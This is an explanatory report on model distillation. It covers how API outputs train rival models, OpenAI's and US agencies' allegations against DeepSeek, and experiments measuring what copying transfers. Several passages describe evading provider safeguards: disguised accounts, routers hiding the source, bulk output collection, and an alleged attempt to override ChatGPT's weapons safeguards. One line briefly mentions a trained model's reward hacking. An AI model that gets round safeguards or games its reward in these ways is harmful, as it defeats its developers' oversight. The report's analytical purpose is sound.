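# Distillation of shared frontier models and the case for withholding access from rivals

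## What is distillation, and why does access to a model allow it?

Distillation is a way of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Companies that build the best models sell access to them, and each good answer a customer receives is a worked example of the skill the customer is paying for. The customer can collect these answers and use them to train its own model, which may then compete with the original. By contrast, a country can buy power from a neighbour's nuclear reactor for decades without learning how to build one, because the electricity carries no information about the reactor.

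In January 2025 the American company OpenAI accused the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, and American companies and agencies have since given distillation as a reason to keep Chinese firms away from their best systems. Distillation also matters for the opposite idea, that a state with a lead in AI might give a rival access to its models as reassurance.

### Models, weights and training

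Frontier models are the most capable models in existence at a given time, so the list changes every few months. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gave Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as examples in April 2026. (Helen Toner heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.)

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns a question into an answer. For the leading models, the file is probably several terabytes, according to Toner, and anyone who has it can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that a commission on US-China relations wrote for Congress, lists DeepSeek's V4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the open models. The leading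 American companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell answers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a query and get a reply. For example, a chatbot on a shop's website can send each shopper's question through an API to a model on the developer's machines.

Developers train a model in stages. First, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from trillions of words of text. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. The developer gives the model example questions paired with good answers, such as several thousand contracts each with a lawyer's summary, and adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the developer strengthens whatever led to the ones that score well. For example, a program might check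 a thousand attempts at one algebra problem and reward those that reach the right number. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that progress depends more and more on these later stages. Another model's answers are also most useful in these stages.

Many current models write out their working before they answer, in text called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. For example, a model asked how many days separate 3 March from 20 April might first write that 28 days of March remain and that April adds 20, then answer "48".

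In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. To distil a model it does not own, the developer needs little more than a paying customer's access. It collects questions in a field where its own model is weak, sends them to the teacher, discards the poor replies and fine-tunes the student on the rest. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, describes a case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays once for the answer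 to a difficult question and can train on it as often as it likes.

The student does not receive the teacher's weights, and the examples don't help it much unless it is already a competent model. Toner told the Senate committee that a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some phases of building its own.

Reinforcement learning also limits what distillation can do. The strongest models now need a lot of it, and it works on the student's own attempts, which the developer has to generate on its own chips. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, makes this point in the Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and adds that generating the attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning. A teacher can still help score the attempts. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial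 Distillation*, a brief from an industry body founded by American frontier developers, describes developers who ask a strong model to grade another model's answers and explain its criteria, then train on the explanations.

### The original sense and the current one

Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three researchers at Google, used the word for moving what a large model had learned into a small one that would be cheap enough to serve to many users. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with compressing models in a similar way some years earlier.

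Their method uses the probabilities that an image-sorting model gives to every possible label. Even the small probabilities of the wrong labels are informative. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being labelled a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being labelled a carrot, and that ratio reflects what the model has learned about which things resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets, after flattening them somewhat so that the small ones would have more influence. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after it also learned to match a large network, which itself made 67. They then repeated the training with every 3 removed from the student's examples. After they corrected one number that made the student answer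 "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

Today distillation mostly means training on text that a teacher model generates. After the words "the capital of Australia is", the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with a higher one for "Canberra" than for "Sydney", but an API customer sees only "Canberra". Lambert concludes that distillation in the strict sense is impossible through such a service because it doesn't expose the probabilities the method needs, and he prefers to call the current practice synthetic data. Toner similarly describes it as prompting one model to produce training material for another.

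Each token of bought text therefore gives the student less information than a soft target would. But an answer can run to thousands of tokens and the customer chooses the questions, which together make up for the difference. A reasoning trace also shows the order of the steps, including the false starts. Good examples of difficult work are also scarce, which is why Lambert calls synthetic data "arguably the single most useful method" researchers have for improving models day to day.

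The term's meaning began to broaden almost at once. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a 2015 thesis, already applied it to any transfer of knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one, whatever made the first cumbersome. The ambiguity still causes problems in policy debates, because evidence about the strict method, in which the teacher's owner can see every probability, does not directly apply to a rival who sees only text. From here on, distillation means training a student on a stronger teacher's outputs, whether probabilities or text.

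### Distillation with permission

Laboratories often distil their own models because, as Hinton and colleagues noted in 2015, large models are slow and costly to run. Toner told the senators that Google makes its quick, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling the larger Gemini models. The Frontier Model Forum also gives the examples of models small enough to run on a phone or laptop and versions for specialised fields such as the life sciences. A company distilling its own model has better material to train on than any outsider, because it can use the probabilities and even the activations, the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer.

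A student model sometimes ends up ahead of its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet, the mid-sized model from the American company Anthropic, outperformed the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. He infers that a laboratory that learns from another's outputs could in principle overtake that other laboratory, though he thinks this is unlikely.

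Outsiders also distil models legitimately. Academics train small models on the answers of commercial ones, and Toner reports that most people in the field accept this as long as the result does not compete commercially with the teacher. According to NDTV, the law does not forbid distillation as such, and the limits come from contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict it unless the company gives permission. Distillation that breaks the terms of the teacher's developer is called unauthorised distillation. American laboratories use the terms "adversarial distillation" and "distillation attacks", which they coined, according to the USCC glossary.

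Those phrases describe the same technique as ordinary distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in making a sharp distinction, concedes that each of the methods on its list also has benign uses. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned about copying by Chinese companies, but their warning also described distillation as legitimate and useful in AI research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. An unauthorised distiller and an ordinary customer may send the same query and differ only in what they do with the reply.

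### The ladder of access

How much of a model a user can copy depends on the access the developer gives. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access, from fully closed through hosted and API access to fully open, and weighed the concentration of power in closed systems against the risks of open ones. Copying calls for a slightly different scale, because hers does not separate APIs that show the model's reasoning from those that hide it.

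| Form of access | What the recipient gets | What it could train on |
|---|---|---|
| Finished results | The developer runs the model and hands over a product, such as a list of candidate drugs | Only the products it receives |
| Chat | A person types questions into a website or app | Answers to questions of its own choosing, at typing speed unless it automates the work |
| API | The recipient's software sends the queries | The same kind of answers, potentially by the million |
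| API with reasoning traces | Each reply includes the model's working | Answers together with the steps behind them |
| Weights | The file itself, on the recipient's own machines | Anything the model can write, plus its probabilities and activations |

Some increases in access matter more than others. Chat and API access differ little, since a chat app is itself software that forwards questions to the model, and a determined user can write a program to do the typing. Access to reasoning traces makes a bigger difference. Developers of reasoning models typically hide the full trace, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google's Gemini quickly went from showing its traces to hiding them. He says OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden traces.

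At every level of access below the weights, the developer keeps the model and can watch how people use it. The researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term structured access for this arrangement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers the developer retains: enforcing its rules, monitoring, and revoking access. A developer that hands over the weights gives up all of these. The same paper cites Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who recommend against unrestricted release of the most capable models and propose staged release and gated access instead.

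Even when the developer holds the weights, however, revoking a customer's access only stops future queries. The customer keeps the answers it has already saved, and any student model trained on them retains what it learned.

### Offers of access

An access offer is a leading state's promise to let a rival use its advanced AI, made to reduce the rival's fear of being left behind. Suppose one state's best model is a year ahead of another's and the gap is widening. Leaders of the second state may come to believe that AI will determine which country is richer and better armed. Toner, who is cautious about the AI companies' forecasts, still thinks the kind of AI they are aiming for would "transform the international order". If those leaders also believe they can never catch up, they will expect waiting to make their position worse. That gives them a motive to skip safety testing, steal model weights,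 or in the extreme case sabotage the leading state's laboratories while they still can.

Access weakens that motive. If the rival's hospitals, factories and scientists can use the leading model, the rival loses less by being second, and the leader eases tensions somewhat without slowing its own work. But the rival will want to know how long the promise would last, because the leader could revoke access during a dispute.

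Talks between Washington and Beijing have not got as far as giving China access to American models. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described their new dialogue in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

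Any offer of access above the lowest level would also give the rival training data. Leakage is the capability a rival keeps after using a shared model, even if access later ends. It shortens the leader's lead, the gap between the two sides' best models, which analysts usually measure in months.

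## What did OpenAI accuse DeepSeek of, and how strong is the evidence?

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, on answers from OpenAI's models. A year later it accused DeepSeek of still collecting such answers. The accusation combines three claims: that DeepSeek's staff got access to OpenAI's models by forbidden means, that they used the answers in training, and that R1 owes its performance to those answers. Records of queries can support the claim about access, but they don't show what DeepSeek did with the answers. A company could also train on another company's answers without gaining much from them. Most public statements since January 2025 have not distinguished between the three claims.

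### From the first sighting to the first accusation

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API. The sources said that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had alerted OpenAI. They thought the group might have broken OpenAI's terms or tried to get round its limits on how much data a customer can take. Bloomberg did not give the number of accounts, the volume of data or the models involved. An ordinary customer with a popular app also draws a lot of text through an API, so the strength of this evidence depends on Microsoft's reasons for linking these people to DeepSeek. Microsoft declined to comment.

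DeepSeek released a general model, V3, in December 2024 and followed it a month later with R1, which builds on V3. It said that R1 matched or beat leading American models on tests of mathematics and general knowledge and had cost a fraction as much to build. On Monday 27 January, American technology companies lost almost $1 trillion in market value. Whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI therefore mattered to investors too, because if R1 had taken part of its skill from OpenAI, its low cost was weaker evidence that a laboratory could build such a model cheaply on its own.

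The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. In the same interview he made the weaker claim that intellectual property theft was "possible", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*. OpenAI was more careful than Sacks, telling reporters on 29 January that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more.

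OpenAI also said that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had closed the accounts involved. But it declined to give details of its evidence against DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) in Fortune. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

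Another difficulty was that the obvious teacher for R1 was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users. Nolan thought the step-by-step answers o1 did show could still have been enough to help train a rival.

### What the House committee added

In 2025, after meetings with American industry leaders, the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models in breach of their developers' terms. According to the committee, DeepSeek's staff hid their identities by using aliases, buying dozens of accounts and paying through a network of international banking channels.

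The committee's most detailed evidence was a statement from OpenAI, which alleged that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its guardrails to extract reasoning outputs, and that R1's reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing. OpenAI also alleged a less obvious kind of borrowing, in which the employees used its models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. For example, a laboratory might ask GPT-4o which of 10,000 solutions written by the laboratory's own model are correct and clear, and then train only on those.

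These allegations were far more specific than anything OpenAI had said in January, but they also came from OpenAI. The committee published only a passage of the document, which it kept in its files. It cited no evidence from inside DeepSeek about how the company trained R1. The American firms that told the committee they had "high confidence" in the finding compete with DeepSeek, and the committee used the finding to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. OpenAI's investigators may well have seen what they described, but outsiders cannot check how they tied the accounts to DeepSeek.

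OpenAI's comparison of R1's reasoning with o1's could have been strong evidence. Only OpenAI could see o1's hidden traces in bulk, and few could have reached the public web before DeepSeek trained R1. If the two models shared many unusual phrases that appeared almost nowhere else, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The passage the committee printed contains no examples, so readers have only OpenAI's word that the match was close.

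### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg in January 2025. Its fullest answer came that September, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from the web and so would have taken in any AI-written text already there. (A base model is what a developer has after the first stage of training, before any fine-tuning.)

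Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a more exact statement from DeepSeek about V3-Base, the base model for both V3 and R1. DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers".

DeepSeek's denial covers the reasoning examples and the base model's training data, but not the examples used to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek reused some of those, the ones without reasoning, for R1. The denial also doesn't address the allegation about grading. The R1 paper describes one grader, which was V3. To teach R1 which of two replies is more helpful, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. This leaves open whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for other grading.

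The referees of the R1 paper could not check DeepSeek's training data because DeepSeek did not publish it. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher describes a published critique of the paper that questioned the review process and called for mandatory data documentation and independent audits.

### What R1-Zero shows

DeepSeek's best evidence that it did not need OpenAI's answers is an experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning without first doing supervised fine-tuning, so the model had no worked solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the problems were in mathematics, coding and logic, where a program could check the answers. The program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the working was set out in the required format, but not on the content of the working.

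They called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 rounds of training, with 512 attempts in each, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sampling several answers to each problem and taking the most common raised the score to 86.7%. R1-Zero's reasoning traces also grew longer, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often while rechecking its work. This weakens the argument from resemblance, because two models trained on similar problems may both learn to stop and check.

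R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, the researchers began R1's training with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Text from another company's model could most easily have entered through those examples, but R1-Zero made its gains without them.

The experiment still depends on the quality of V3-Base. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explained that if the right answer is already among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, this kind of training can move it to the top. V3-Base guessed well from the start, and the article raised the possibility that OpenAI's answers on the web had helped. OpenAI's models may have contributed to R1 indirectly, but most developers who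 train on recent web pages get the same help without an OpenAI account.

### Why a model might call itself ChatGPT

Some early users noticed that a DeepSeek model occasionally called itself ChatGPT and took this as proof of copying, but it is weak evidence. A language model has no built-in record of who trained it, so it answers "Which model are you?" with words that are likely given its training. People have posted a vast number of ChatGPT conversations online, and DeepSeek's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 could therefore have picked up the name even if nobody at DeepSeek had ever sent OpenAI a query.

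A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on replies from OpenAI's models, because a careful distiller would search those replies for "ChatGPT" and delete or edit every match before training. This takes only a few lines of code.

### OpenAI's second accusation

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the China committee again, this time about DeepSeek's conduct since R1. It described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and said it had detected new, disguised methods of evading its defences, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026). A Reuters report carried by The News quoted more specific passages. OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways to reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation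 automatically.

A router is a service that passes a customer's question to whichever developer's model the customer chooses. If a programmer in Hangzhou pays a router based in another country to query an OpenAI model, OpenAI sees a query from the router rather than from the programmer.

The letter also alleged that DeepSeek had relied on unauthorised resellers of OpenAI's services, and that there were possible efforts to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) from FDD, a national security research institute. In the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of querying its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, as Just Security recounts.

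The letter strengthens the case that DeepSeek's staff had access. Code written to collect another model's outputs in bulk is also a good sign of how they intended to use those outputs. But the passages Reuters quoted give no dates, volumes or account records, and they describe conduct OpenAI observed well after DeepSeek finished R1. OpenAI declined to comment on the letter, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

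Others treated the older charge as settled. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In written testimony to the committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He added that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve R1's performance. But external data can mean any data from outside the company, and DeepSeek says it licenses some datasets from other firms.

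### The agencies' advisory

American security agencies first set out a detailed public case in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate synthetic training data for its models, including R1. They named twelve American models as sources of the data and made similar accusations against five other Chinese companies. The part on DeepSeek contains no logs or sample outputs, and the agencies did not explain how they determined which outputs were used to train which model.

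The dates in that part are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek had published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have helped train the original versions. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and the two Gemini 2.5 models on the list also came out after R1.

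Later versions of DeepSeek's models could explain some of this. DeepSeek had updated R1 by June 2025, and FDD notes that some developers then claimed the new version had learned from Gemini. DeepSeek also released V3.1 in August 2025 and the final version of V3.2 that December. If "R1 and V3" refers to both model families, V3.2 could have drawn on everything in the list. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, so the agencies got either the period or the list wrong. They may have meant late 2025, the period they gave for several other companies.

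The list is therefore weak evidence about the version of R1 that shook the markets. When DeepSeek released it, the only listed models on sale were GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one that the agencies called "GPT-4 Mini", which doesn't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. The list also omits o1, the most likely source of the reasoning outputs that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting. The skills that the agencies said DeepSeek distilled are mostly legal work, question answering, writing and coaching, and none of the nine entries is mathematics, for which R1 became known.

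The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They did not estimate how much that data had cost or saved. DeepSeek gave the figure in its technical report on V3, where it explained that the amount covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The $5.6 million was therefore not the full cost of developing a frontier model, whether or not DeepSeek had copied anything.

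The agencies were cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them.

### Denials from Beijing and the charge of hypocrisy

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but Chinese officials responded within a day. The Foreign Ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use. It added that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's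 *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. That is a fair description of what they published about DeepSeek. But the ministry mainly argued that distillation is normal, and did not deny that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's answers.

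Critics were complaining of a double standard before the advisory. When OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in January 2025, the New York Times and other publishers were already suing OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission or payment. Critics thought OpenAI was objecting to what it had done to others. American companies have also trained on one another's outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

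In OpenAI's defence, the two cases involve different conduct. AI developers say they train on publicly available material, whereas OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek's staff used a service whose terms forbid building competing models and disguised themselves to get round a block. A publisher could answer that putting an article online doesn't give anyone permission to copy it for profit, and the lawsuits are partly about that question. The charge of hypocrisy is a reason to give OpenAI less sympathy, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's allegations are true.

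### How well the evidence supports each claim

DeepSeek's staff probably used disguised means to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI runs the service and can see the accounts and queries. Microsoft's researchers reportedly noticed the large flows of data before R1 came out, when nobody yet had a reason to explain away its success, although the press reported this only afterwards. Anthropic has reported similar behaviour by DeepSeek on its own service. The main doubt is whether the accounts were linked to DeepSeek, since neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has shown publicly how it made that connection.

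It is less certain that DeepSeek trained on the answers. It probably did for some of its later models, because people seldom write code to collect outputs for distillation and then leave them unused. For the original R1, the evidence is OpenAI's unpublished comparison of reasoning styles and a government list made up mostly of models that did not yet exist. DeepSeek's researchers specifically denied to the *Nature* referees that they had used copied reasoning examples, and a false denial would badly damage their reputations. But DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's models for grading or for other kinds of examples without contradicting the denial.

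The claim that R1's performance depended on OpenAI's answers has the least support. R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on the mathematics test by practising on problems with known answers. That experiment is not conclusive, because DeepSeek ran it and kept the data private. But the method is public, and one researcher told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work applying reinforcement learning to language models might have taken inspiration from R1. OpenAI's answers could still have saved DeepSeek time or improved R1's writing and general conversation. Gains in those two skills would fit the agencies' list of distilled skills better than a gain in mathematics.

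## How much capability can be copied through an API, and at what cost?

A developer that already has a competent model can copy much of a single skill, such as solving contest mathematics, by training on about a thousand of a stronger model's answers. It can't get a frontier model's full range of abilities that way, because much of what the student model needs has to come from its own developer. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained student models openly and published the results, whereas outsiders have to guess what went into R1's training.

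### Training a student step by step

Suppose a company's model is bad at spotting risky clauses in contracts. Its engineers first choose which contracts to ask about. The student model will learn only from these, so they include leases, loans and employment agreements, some of which the student currently gets wrong. They send each contract to the teacher's API, ask for a list of the risks, and save the replies. They may ask about the same contract several times and keep the best reply.

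Then they filter the replies, since some will be refusals, near-copies of one another, or wrong. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution, but a lawyer or another model has to check replies about contracts.

The engineers fine-tune the student on the remaining pairs of contracts and replies. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant method when the teacher's owner provides only text. The training counts the student's errors on the reply but not on the contract, so the student learns to review contracts, not to write them.

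The teacher can also act as a grader in reinforcement learning. The student writes several reviews of a new contract, the teacher scores each one, and training makes the student more likely to write reviews like the high-scoring ones. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a version in which the grading relies on four teacher replies and a rubric of 4 to 12 items. For a lease, one item might be "notices that the landlord can raise the rent at any time". *SODA* describes another version, in which a second network learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and the student earns a reward for replies that this network scores highly.

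Grading by a model is most useful where no program can mark the work, but the model being trained can learn to raise its score without doing the task any better, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek used a model's preferences as a reward in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

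### What an API that returns only text leaves out

Fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from its target. When the customer has only the teacher's text, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the question, the y's are the n tokens of the teacher's reply, and q is the probability the student gives to each token after reading the question and the reply so far. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the student gives it 0.99.

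A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities, which are p in the next formula, can use a more informative loss:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1}) \log q(v \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

The second sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so the student learns how likely each alternative was as well as which token the teacher chose.

Suppose that, for the earlier question about Australia's capital, the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10%. One student gives Canberra 50%, Sydney 40% and "carrot" 10%, while another gives Canberra 50%, Sydney 10% and "carrot" 40%. If the teacher replies "Canberra", the text loss is 0.69 for both students, although the second is plainly worse. The probability loss is 0.72 for the first student and 0.85 for the second.

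Hinton and colleagues flattened the teacher's probabilities by raising a setting called the temperature, T. A model computes a raw score z for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

If two tokens have scores of 5 and 1, the first is about 55 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 4. Hinton and colleagues used the same high temperature for the teacher and the student during training, then set the student's back to 1.

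*KDExplainer* (2021) writes the full objective as a weighted sum of two parts, one for matching the teacher and one for giving the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues included the correct answers because a small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and erring towards the truth helps. They also multiplied the teacher's part by T squared, because flattening reduces its effect on the student's weights by about that factor.

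Text carries some information about the probabilities. If a customer asked the same question a thousand times, "Sydney" would appear in about a hundred replies, and the average text loss would approach the probability loss at a temperature of 1. But it would take about 100,000 replies to see a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 once, and a long answer has thousands of positions, each with its own set of alternatives. Learning the probabilities is therefore much more expensive when an API returns only text.

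An API customer who cannot see the teacher's token probabilities also loses a way to correct the student's own writing. A developer with the teacher's weights can have the student write an answer, then check how likely the teacher would have been to write each token. This shows where the student's reasoning goes wrong. The customer can only ask the teacher for a written judgement of the answer. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies that found it important for the student to learn from its own responses.

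*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* compares training a student model on a teacher's text with methods that use the teacher's probabilities. The student was Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, and the teacher was a larger Qwen3 model. On four sets of contest mathematics problems, the student averaged 15.6% before training and the teacher 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student to 17.3%, while two methods that used the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8% and 35.3%. Those two methods also trained on the student's own attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the probabilities. Other students have gained far more than 1.7 points from text alone.

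### The early finding that students copied style

In 2023 many developers of open models fine-tuned them on ChatGPT's answers, and some of the results looked nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation improved the models' style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble seeing the difference. For example, an imitation model might answer a medical question in ChatGPT's confident tone and neat layout but give the wrong dose.

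The researchers concluded that a company could protect its advantage by training a powerful base model, because rivals could not close the gap by fine-tuning weaker models on that model's answers. But they also concluded that if two companies had equally good base models, one could easily mimic the other's behaviour without paying people to write examples.

Later results are consistent with the second conclusion. By 2025 Alibaba, Meta and others had published much stronger base models than LLaMA, the Meta model that the 2023 paper compared with ChatGPT. Some teacher models also wrote out long reasoning by then, and student models trained on it made large gains in problem solving, where imitation had previously failed.

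### DeepSeek's small students

DeepSeek made the best-known of these students by fine-tuning six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with its own model, R1. The students ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on them, though it expected that this would have improved them substantially.

It also ran a comparison without a teacher, giving Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on three tests: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students; GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

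| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7 billion weights | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone, 32 billion weights | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

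The 32-billion-parameter student beat the model trained only by reinforcement learning on all three tests. Its lead was more than 25 points in mathematics, where it scored within about 7 points of a teacher with around 20 times as many parameters. DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn by reinforcement learning alone, and may still not do as well as distilled ones.

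Copying was uneven in the smallest student, which solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse in science and programming. Its science score of 33.8% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. It had learned how to work through contest problems, but a model that small can't store much physics or chemistry.

These results come from the teacher's own developer, which could generate as much of R1's complete reasoning as it wanted. A customer that sees only R1's final answers would probably get weaker results.

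### A thousand examples or fewer

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *s1* that a student model could make large gains from far fewer than 800,000 samples. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning traces, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. The student beat OpenAI's o1-preview on contest mathematics by up to 27%. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the first traces came from Google's Gemini, and the researchers later replaced them with traces from R1.

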